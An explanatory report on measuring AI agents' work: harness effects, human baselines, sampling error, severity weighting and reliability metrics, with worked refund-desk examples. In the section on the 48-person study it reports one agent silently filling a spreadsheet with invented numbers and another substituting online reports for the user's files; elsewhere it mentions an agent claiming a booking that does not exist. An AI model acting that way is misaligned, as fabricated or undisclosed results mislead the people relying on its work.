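# Measuring how well AI agents do their work: comparison with human workers, comparison between versions, and monitoring in use

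## What is compared, and what a fair comparison needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, databases or code. While a chatbot can tell a customer what the refund policy is, an agent can also look up the order, apply the policy, pay the refund and write to the customer. Organisations now give agents a lot of work that employees used to do, such as deciding claims, writing reports and changing software. The people responsible for that work need to know how good it is, but a score means little by itself, because a 4% error rate may be unacceptable in one office and an improvement in another. Measuring an agent's work therefore mostly means comparing it with the work of people, another version of the agent, or the same agent some months earlier.

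The insurer Allianz has used agents in Australia since July 2025 for one kind of small, frequent claim, for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide whose home loses power for 20 hours and who files an online claim for AUD 250. Seven agents process the claim. A planner starts the process while a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarises these decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee reviews the claim less than five minutes after Laura files it.

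*For People. For Pets. For Trust*, which Allianz updated in March 2026, reports that such claims under AUD 500 now take less than one day, down from about seven. Both accounts report speed, but neither reports how often the agents recommend the wrong amount or turn down a valid claim, or how often employees did so before. A claim that Allianz settled wrongly within a day would count as a success on the published figures.

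Laura's claim is a *case*: one unit of work that an organisation can give to a person or an agent and then judge.

### An agent is more than its model

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and determines when it stops, though it is natural to call the agent by the model's name. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and model together.

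The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a larger difference, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so someone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the agent for a result caused by the connection.

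Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found that the model mattered more. It tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the fit between particular models and harnesses for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the harness accounts for a smaller share of the variation when the models differ widely in strength. When Wang and colleagues looked at only three of their models, the harness did matter more than the model on one kind of task, finding facts in long patient records. An organisation choosing among the leading models is probably closer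 to the situation Zhang and colleagues describe. But even in *MedicalHarness*, the harness and its fit with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation, so the model's name alone is not enough to describe what was tested.

Measurements should apply to an *agent version*, which is one exact combination of model, instructions, tools, data sources and settings. Changing any of them makes a new version. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, notes that a changed setting can affect the quality of the output while the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. Popular harnesses for coding agents have more than two releases a day, according to a study cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* Two tests run a week apart may well have measured different versions, and only a record of the version used in each test will show whether they did.

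### Three comparisons

Comparing an agent with people helps an organisation decide whether to hand the work over. It requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of specified people on the same cases under stated conditions. The choice of people and conditions matters because an agent might outperform new staff in the busiest week of the year but do worse than experienced staff with time to spare.

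Comparing versions helps with a different decision, whether to replace the one already running. A newer version is not always better. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose companies had changed the model inside a live application in the past year, 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

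Comparing an agent now with the same agent earlier shows whether quality is holding up, but it can be hard to know that the agent is the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. None of these altered a model, but users correctly complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic had trouble at first telling the complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. The users believed they were comparing the same agent over time, but they were comparing different versions. The cases can also change while the version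 stays fixed, as when a storm season brings an insurer a different sort of claim.

### What all three need

An invented example will help here. A refund-claims desk handles 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 70% are simple (an unopened item, returned on time, with a receipt) and 30% are hard (partial damage, a disputed delivery, no receipt). The people at the desk get 2% of simple claims and 10% of hard claims wrong. Their overall error rate is

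0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% = 1.4% + 3.0% = 4.4%,

or 440 wrong decisions a month, 140 on simple claims and 300 on hard ones.

Suppose the desk in this invented example brings in an agent that decides every simple claim and passes every hard one to a person (a step known as escalation). The agent gets 3% of its claims wrong, whereas people get only 2% of simple claims wrong. The desk now makes 210 errors on simple claims and still makes 300 on hard ones, so the monthly total rises from 440 to 510. The agent's 3% error rate is lower than the 4.4% for people only because the figure for people includes hard claims.

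Both sides must therefore face the same cases, and the result must count every case, including those the agent passed on. The same mistake is easy to make with real systems. Allianz reports that fully automatic processing covered 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, and that the system sends a case to human experts when it is uncertain. An error rate for the automated half would have to be compared with the human error rate on that same half, which is presumably the easier one.

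Cases that end with no answer are just as easy to leave out of a comparison. Wang and colleagues checked how often each harness produced an answer they could score on two of their four kinds of task. The rates differed by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. But on the questions every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. An analyst who dropped the unanswered cases would have concluded that the harnesses performed about equally well, even though a model using one of them ran out of time on 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

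Both sides also need *the same standard*, and it must be clear enough to apply. Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a piece of work passes. In an example from its guide, a refund agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, and send a confirmation, and the system must then show the refund as processed. The last check covers the outcome because an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. For a fair comparison, people must meet every requirement too. If an agent would fail for paying the right amount without verifying identity, a clerk who does the same must also fail. Unwritten rules can make the comparison unfair to the agent. If everyone at the invented desk knows to refund postage on faulty goods but nobody put it in the agent's instructions,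 the agent will fail those claims, and the failures will reflect the instructions as much as the agent's ability.

A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, then judges the work. The grader should be *unbiased*, meaning that it cannot tell whose work it is judging, has no stake in the answer, and reaches its verdict independently. Independence is easy to lose without noticing. Allianz's managers have dashboards that compare the agents' outputs with the actual outcomes of claims, but in Laura's case the employee who decides the outcome has first read the audit agent's summary. If employees rely on such summaries, the dashboards will show agreement even where agent and employee are both wrong. Having a second employee decide a sample of the claims without seeing the summary would avoid this problem.

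### Enough cases: sampling error

Nobody at the invented desk knows that the error rate is 4.4%. To find out exactly, someone would have to re-examine all 10,000 claims. Suppose instead that a manager draws 400 at random and has them carefully checked. On average such a sample contains 17.6 wrong decisions, but any particular sample may contain more or fewer, purely by the luck of the draw. This is *sampling error*, and its typical size, the standard error, follows from a short formula, where *p* is the true error rate and *n* the number of cases:

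standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.044 × 0.956 / 400 ) ≈ 0.0103

The standard error is about one percentage point. Roughly 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here means within about 2.0 points, or between 2.4% and 6.4%. One manager might find 10 wrong claims and another 25 at the same desk in the same month, simply because they checked different samples.

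In practice the manager has one sample and works backwards. Say it contains 18 errors, or 4.5%. Putting 4.5% into the formula gives a *95% confidence interval* of about 2.5% to 6.5%: the range of true error rates that fits the sample at that level. The 95% describes the method. If many managers drew samples and built intervals in this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. (The short formula is rough when errors are few; with no errors in the sample it would give an interval of zero width, which is absurd. A better one, the Wilson interval, gives 2.9% to 7.0% here.)

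Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases, 1,600 instead of 400. Estimates for parts of the sample are less precise than those for the whole. About 120 of the 400 claims will be hard ones, and for those the 10% error rate has a margin of more than five points either way. An agent with an error rate one point lower than the desk's would prevent 100 wrong decisions a month, but that difference could easily go undetected with samples of 400. The number of claims the desk handles hardly affects precision, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for 100,000 claims as for 10,000.

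An agent can also handle the same case differently from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. The result of a single run through 400 claims therefore depends on how the agent happened to behave in that run as well as on which claims were sampled.

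Adding more cases does not make up for failing the other requirements. If the claims are easy or the grader is lenient, testing ten thousand claims will produce a narrow confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

### Passing the test and failing the customer

Many organisations run tests that miss failures customers later encounter. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen at least one AI agent or language-model feature pass internal testing and then fail in front of customers within the past 12 months. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 56% of IT professionals could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

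A small test can miss a fault by chance. If a fault affects one case in a hundred, a test of 50 cases has about a 60% chance of not including it. At the invented desk, which handles 10,000 claims a month, the same fault would affect about 100 customers a month. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which is reasonable early in development, when each change has a large effect, but is far too few to certify an agent for that many claims.

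The 61% comes from a survey of 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, so it may not hold for companies in general. It is the share of organisations that had at least one failure in a year, not the share of tested agents that fail, and a company that releases something every week has many more chances to be counted. In an earlier wave covering 157 enterprises, published as VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half reported such a failure. Even if both groups had been random samples, an eleven-point gap would be about the most that sampling error alone could explain, so the two figures are weak evidence that the problem got worse over the summer. Both figures do indicate that such failures are common among the organisations that responded.

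## Choosing what to measure: quality, severity and consistency

An agent can pay a customer the right refund and still do the job badly. It might skip the identity check, change another customer's order, or refuse the same claim on another run. An error rate alone does not show these problems. Before measuring anything, an organisation has to write down what good work is and decide how much worse some mistakes are than others. It also has to test whether the agent's results are consistent.

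### A written standard for each case

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test of 507 office tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. In each, the agent talks to a simulated customer and works in a simulated company's records. For example, when a customer wants a refund on part of an order, the agent must find the right order and item, check that the item is eligible, ask for any missing confirmation and change only the relevant record. A program then checks the records to confirm that the order is in the correct state, the right refund exists, and no unrelated customer or item has changed. The task passes only if every check passes.

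These checks apply to the result, so an agent can reach it by any valid route. A standard that required an exact sequence of steps would fail good work done in an unusual way. A sensible rule is to check a step only if skipping it would be wrong even when the result is right. For example, Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips identity verification because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but anyone who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

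At the invented refund desk, suppose a customer reports that a $60 lamp arrived with a scratched base, and the policy allows 30% back for cosmetic damage. The standard for that claim might look like this:

| Check | What it looks at | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent approves the claim | Result | Moderate |
| The refund is $18 | Result | Minor |
| The money goes to the customer who paid | Result | Serious |
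| No other order or account changes | Side effects | Serious |
| The agent verified the customer's identity first | Step | Moderate |

Adding checks makes a standard stricter. If an agent passes each of five checks 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it passes all five in 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of cases. So two offices that use different numbers of checks would report different error rates for the same work, which is a good reason to record the result of each check as well as the overall verdict.

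A case can go wrong without producing an error message. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally, after the agent had made technically valid changes to the records.

### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The people at the invented desk make 440 errors a month. Suppose 350 of these are minor (a refund off by a few dollars), 80 are moderate (a valid claim refused) and 10 are serious (a large refund paid to the wrong person). An agent handling the same 10,000 claims makes 300 errors, but 40 of them are serious. The managers decide that a moderate error does as much harm as 5 minor ones, and a serious error as much as 50 minor ones.

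| | Minor (weight 1) | Moderate (weight 5) | Serious (weight 50) | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 350 | 80 | 10 | 440 | 1,250 |
| Agent | 180 | 80 | 40 | 300 | 2,580 |

In this invented example the agent makes 32% fewer errors and does about twice as much harm. Dividing the harm into two factors shows why:

harm per claim = share of claims with an error × average severity of an error

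Multiplying the error rate by the average severity of an error gives about 0.125 for people (4.4% × 2.84) and 0.258 for the agent (3.0% × 8.6). The agent makes errors less often, but they are about three times as severe on average.

The result depends on how errors are weighted. The agent avoids 170 minor errors and adds 30 serious ones, so it does more harm only if a serious error counts for more than 170 / 30 ≈ 5.7 minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues use weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which make a serious error four times as bad as a minor one. With those weights the agent would do slightly less harm, with a weighted error total of 125 against 137.5. A manager who chose the weights after seeing the results could get either answer, so the desk should set them beforehand, preferably based on what each kind of error costs to correct. Someone must also assign each error a severity level, as experts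 did for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks.

Serious errors are also the hardest to count. A random sample of 400 claims would contain, on average, 1.6 of the agent's serious errors and 0.4 of the people's, far too few to compare. If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 400 claims that is 0.75%, or 75 serious errors a month. A program that compares every refund with the original payment would find more serious errors than any affordable sample.

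### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

An agent with 60% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 60% of tasks, or it might have a 60% chance of success on every task. An organisation can work with the first kind of agent, which is predictable, by giving the other tasks to people. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be reliable anyway, but no current agent is close to that on realistic work.

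Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will meet. They instead derived twelve measures from four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

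| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
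| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
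| | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity weight among tasks in which it broke one |

The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1. An agent that falls from 80% accuracy to 72% on reworded instructions scores 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

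An example shows how the predictability measures differ. Two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. Agent A is 70% confident about every task, while Agent B is 95% confident about the tasks it gets right and 30% confident about those it gets wrong. The calibration score groups tasks by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the average gap, weighted by group size, from 1. A has no gap and scores a perfect 1, while B has gaps of 5 and 30 points and scores 0.875. But B's confidence separates its successes from its failures perfectly, so it can be used to decide which results a person should check, and A's can't. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability to separate successes from failures, and gives A 0.79 and B 0.97.

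Safety follows the same two-factor formula as the harm at the refund desk:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

and the safety score is 1 minus the risk. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* has a real case of the trade-off. One agent broke a rule on 12% of tasks and another on 14%, but the first agent's violations were worse (an average severity of 0.60 against 0.50), so both had a risk of about 0.07.

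The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% should not get a high score. But their separate safety score would still give that agent 0.99 if a catastrophe has a weight of 1. Anyone using the safety score should also look at the number of severe violations.

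### A mistake in the outcome formula

An early version of the study calculated outcome consistency differently, by dividing the variance of a task's results by *p*(1 − *p*) to remove the effect of accuracy and subtracting the ratio from 1. But for *K* yes/no results the sample variance always equals *K*/(*K* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*), so with five runs the ratio is 1.25 whether the agent succeeded once or four times. The ratio differs only when all runs agree and the variance is zero, so the measure in effect counted the tasks with unanimous runs. The older scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the customer-service test τ-bench show this, as all 13 correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 26. For example, a score of 0.77 corresponds to 20 tasks and 0.50 to 13.

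Readers spotted the mistake, and the newest version uses (2*p* − 1)² instead. With five runs, a task now scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The correction works less well with fewer runs. With three, a task can only score 1 or 1/9, so the measure again depends only on how many tasks had the same result in every run. This seems to have happened on the study's own dashboard. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of 26 tasks) but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task). The outcome score of 0.829 is what three runs per task would give if 21 tasks had the same result every time. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.33 with three runs and 0.20 with five, so scores are comparable only when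 the number of runs per task is the same.

An agent can also score high on consistency by reliably failing. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scores 0.761 for outcome consistency, not far below GPT-5.5, but its accuracy is 20.5%. If both had three runs per task, the figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, while Haiku solved at most three in all three runs and failed at least 16 in all three. It is clearer to report which tasks an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does.

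### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

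The protocol calls for five runs of each task and five paraphrases of each instruction, written as hurried customers type, with abbreviations and typos. To test how the agent handles faults, a program interferes with 20% of tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts and server errors. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and the language model GPT-4o checks for broken rules and rates how severe the errors are.

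Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Calibration improved in newer models. Discrimination did not improve reliably, and on GAIA it stagnated or got worse, so an agent's confidence may be right on average without identifying the cases it will get wrong. On τ-bench, confidence helped modestly to pick out the successes, and only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. This is a problem for anyone using confidence to decide which claims go to a person. Princeton's *Key Findings* adds that newer models break far fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

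Most agents coped well with faults and changed data formats, but several had trouble with reworded instructions. The fault test may have been easier than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that creates a fault also tries up to three times to recover from it, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the study ran that code, the agent saw an error on only 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 2% of calls.

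The gap between accuracy and reliability is partly a result of how the scores work. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five τ-bench tasks but still scored 0.70 for overall reliability, partly because its robustness was near-perfect. An agent that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 for reliability, closing 63% of the distance between Haiku's score and a perfect one. It closed 74% of the distance for accuracy, so reliability lagged modestly. The lag is larger on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test gives the least accurate agent 12.9% for accuracy and 0.69 for reliability, and the most accurate agent 79.2% and 0.84. By the same calculation, the most accurate agent closed 76% of the distance for accuracy and 48% for reliability.

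Predictability is also not fully separate from accuracy. An agent that is always fully confident gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, and most of the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench. For all 13 agents on Princeton's older τ-bench page, predictability is within 11 points of accuracy. An organisation will therefore learn more from the individual measures than from the overall score.

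### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The 15 models are now dated, but newer tests have repeated the part of the study that is easiest to copy, running the same task many times. They usually report two figures: how often an agent succeeds in *at least one of k runs* (written pass@k) and how often it succeeds in *all k* (written pass^k). If an agent has a 90% chance on every run and the runs are independent, eight runs all succeed 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. But an average of 90% can come about in other ways:

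| Agent with 90% average success | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every case | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always right on 80% of cases, right half the time on the rest | 99.9% | 80% |
| Always right on 90% of cases, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

If the invented desk ran any of these agents once on each of its 10,000 claims, it would expect 1,000 wrong decisions. What the desk can do about the errors depends on how they are distributed. If an agent always fails on the same kind of claim, the desk can correct the agent's instructions or give those claims to people. The desk can often detect scattered errors by running the agent twice on each claim and comparing the decisions. Scattered errors are also unfair, because customers with identical claims get different answers.

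Real agents fall between these patterns. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single runs. It succeeded in all eight runs on 44% of tasks and in at least one of the eight on 87%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks (0.69⁸), so its successes were concentrated on particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of single runs, and in all eight runs on 13% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 succeeded in 28% and 29% of single runs, but Gemini solved 18% of tasks in all eight runs and Kimi solved none that consistently.

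Li and colleagues ran each of their office tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of the tasks on a single run and 47.5% on all 20 runs. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% at least once but only 11% every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar gap for coding agents, whose scores are two to three times lower when they must succeed in all three runs than when they must succeed in at least one.

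Measuring whether an agent succeeds in at least one of several runs is useful when something can identify the successful run, as a test suite can for code. If an agent decided the same refund claim eight times, nobody would know which decision was right without checking the claim, and an agent that acted on all eight could pay the customer eight times.

To estimate success in all *k* runs, *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a standard formula. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded,

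pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for two runs is 28/45, or 62%. For eight runs it is 1/45, or 2.2%, although an agent with a true 80% chance per run would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The formula is right on average but very rough for any one case, so it needs averaging over many cases.

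Repeated runs also take up part of the testing budget. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. With *M* cases and *N* runs of each,

variance = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / *N*) / *M*

Repeating runs on the same cases reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from the agent's own variability. With a budget of 400 runs, running the agent in the middle row of the table once on each of 400 cases gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while running it five times on each of 80 cases gives 2.5 points. It is therefore better to estimate the error rate from many different cases, and to repeat a smaller set to measure consistency.

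Some work needs little consistency. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be worse if it produced the same ideas every time, as Rabanser and colleagues note. They also point out that varying the route to a solution can help an agent get round unexpected obstacles, although it makes the work harder to audit. Inconsistency does less damage when a person reviews each result before it takes effect, as a programmer does with suggested code. Even at a refund desk, the wording of letters can vary from run to run as long as the decision and the amount stay the same.

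## Building the human baseline

Once an organisation has a written standard, it can measure how often people meet it. That rate depends heavily on who the people are and how they work.

### Which people

Suppose ten clerks work at the invented refund desk, and each decides 1,000 claims a month with the same mix of simple and hard ones. Two specialists get 2% of their claims wrong, six experienced clerks 4%, and two newcomers 8%, so the average error rate is 4.4%. An agent gets 3% of the same claims wrong.

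| Baseline | Human error rate | The agent's 3% is |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 8% | 5 points lower |
| All ten clerks | 4.4% | 1.4 points lower |
| Experienced clerks | 4% | 1 point lower |
| Specialists | 2% | 1 point higher |

The desk should base its comparison on the people whose work the agent would take over. If the agent would take a share of every clerk's claims, the baseline should include all ten clerks. If it would replace the temporary staff hired for the holiday season, newcomers are the fairer baseline, even though beating them sounds less impressive.

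Some studies compare AI with the best of a group, which is a harder test. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this with AI researchers. The model under test proposes experiments on a research problem, such as choosing training data, then reads the results and proposes more. A separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments, for models and people alike, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each task, and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. They then calculated

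compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score.

If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert has after 40, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 over six runs per task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

On average, Opus 5.5 beat the best of about three expert attempts per task, not the best of 24, because the study's 24 experts were spread over eight tasks. The multiplier would probably have been higher against the average expert and lower, perhaps below 1, against the best of 24 people on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the confidence interval by redrawing tasks and runs, so it doesn't cover how much the result would change with a different group of experts.

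Taking the best attempt makes sense in research, where a team can score several results and keep the best one. It makes little sense at a refund desk. If three clerks independently decided every claim and only the best decision counted, the invented desk's error rate would be about

0.70 × 0.02³ + 0.30 × 0.10³ ≈ 0.03%,

or three errors a month instead of 440. No desk could work that way, because nobody there knows which of three conflicting decisions is right.

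Using the best clerk as the baseline is more realistic, but a small trial can easily exaggerate how good that clerk is. Suppose ten clerks who all have a true error rate of 4.4% decide 100 claims each. By luck alone, the best of them will typically make only one or two errors. The best clerk should therefore be picked using one set of claims and their error rate measured on another.

### How many people

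A baseline can cover many claims and still be unreliable if few people decided them. Depending on which three of the ten clerks take part, their true average error rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 6.7%, and adding more claims would not correct this. For people drawn at random from a large workforce,

variance of the baseline = variance between people / number of people + average variance within a person / number of cases.

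If the clerks in a large company varied as much as the ten at this desk, splitting 400 claims among three clerks would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Splitting them among ten would reduce it to 1.2 points, and splitting them among forty would reduce it to 1.1. Spreading the work over more people therefore improves a baseline with little extra effort when each case takes minutes. It takes much more effort when each case takes days, which is why studies of long tasks often have only three or four people per task.

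### Forty-eight people and four agents on the same tasks

One such study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), compared people and agents directly on 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design, such as matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The researchers estimate that the skills involved cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 American occupations that use computers. They left out communication and decision-making. Programs checked the work at several points in each task.

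For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork after reviewing their education, current work, portfolios and client ratings. This produced 48 human work sessions. The researchers did not control the freelancers' level of expertise, and found that it varied. Four agent setups also attempted every task once, for 64 runs in all. The setups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

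A recording of a person working contains thousands of key presses and clicks, while an agent can write a whole file in one action, so the researchers converted both into steps that could be compared. They first merged repeated key presses and scrolls, which cut the average human session from 5,831 actions to 981, and then split each session wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and wrote down the goal of each resulting step, such as formatting a spreadsheet. The researchers divided the agents' runs into steps in the same way, then used a model to match the human steps to the agent steps and corrected the matches by hand.

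People and agents shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. Within those steps, people moved between spreadsheets, slide software and design tools, whereas agents wrote programs for almost everything, including logos.

The agents were much faster and cheaper than people, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, not counting the time needed to check the results.

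Some of the failures looked like finished work. One agent could not extract the data from scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not disclose this. Another struggled to extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, and searched for reports online instead.

People also did things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's page worked only on laptops. The organisation should decide whether this counts in people's favour, and include the decision in the written standard, before anyone starts work.

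With three people per task, one person's bad day can lower the human success rate on that task by a third, so the study is more informative about the 16 tasks together than about any one of them. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the study also can't show how consistent an agent is. The agents date from 2025 and use models well behind today's, so the size of the quality gap is out of date. The invented data is still a good reason to check the content of an agent's work as well as its form.

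### Tools, including AI

Wang, Shao and colleagues let people use any software they liked, and about a quarter of the human sessions involved AI. Most of these people used it for a single step, such as getting ideas for a design, and they worked 24.3% faster than people who didn't use AI. Those who handed AI the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug what it produced. But only about three of the 48 sessions were like this, and the researchers suggest that less skilled workers may be more likely to hand over the whole task. The slowdown may therefore be due as much to the workers' lower skill as to their use of AI.

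The version of the tool matters too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A baseline of people using AI can become outdated when their tools change, so the record should include the tool's version.

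If clerks at the invented desk already use an AI assistant, a baseline that includes it is the better guide to whether the agent should take over, because clerks there no longer work without it. But that baseline measures the clerk and assistant together, and if the assistant runs on the same model as the agent, both sides may make the same mistakes. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure human judgement, so they barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

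### Context, and how METR times people

The best-known human baseline in AI testing is the time a human expert takes to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the task length, measured in expert time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent spends on it.

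METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's human time is the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts' completion times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours.

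The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula, where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted for each agent:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

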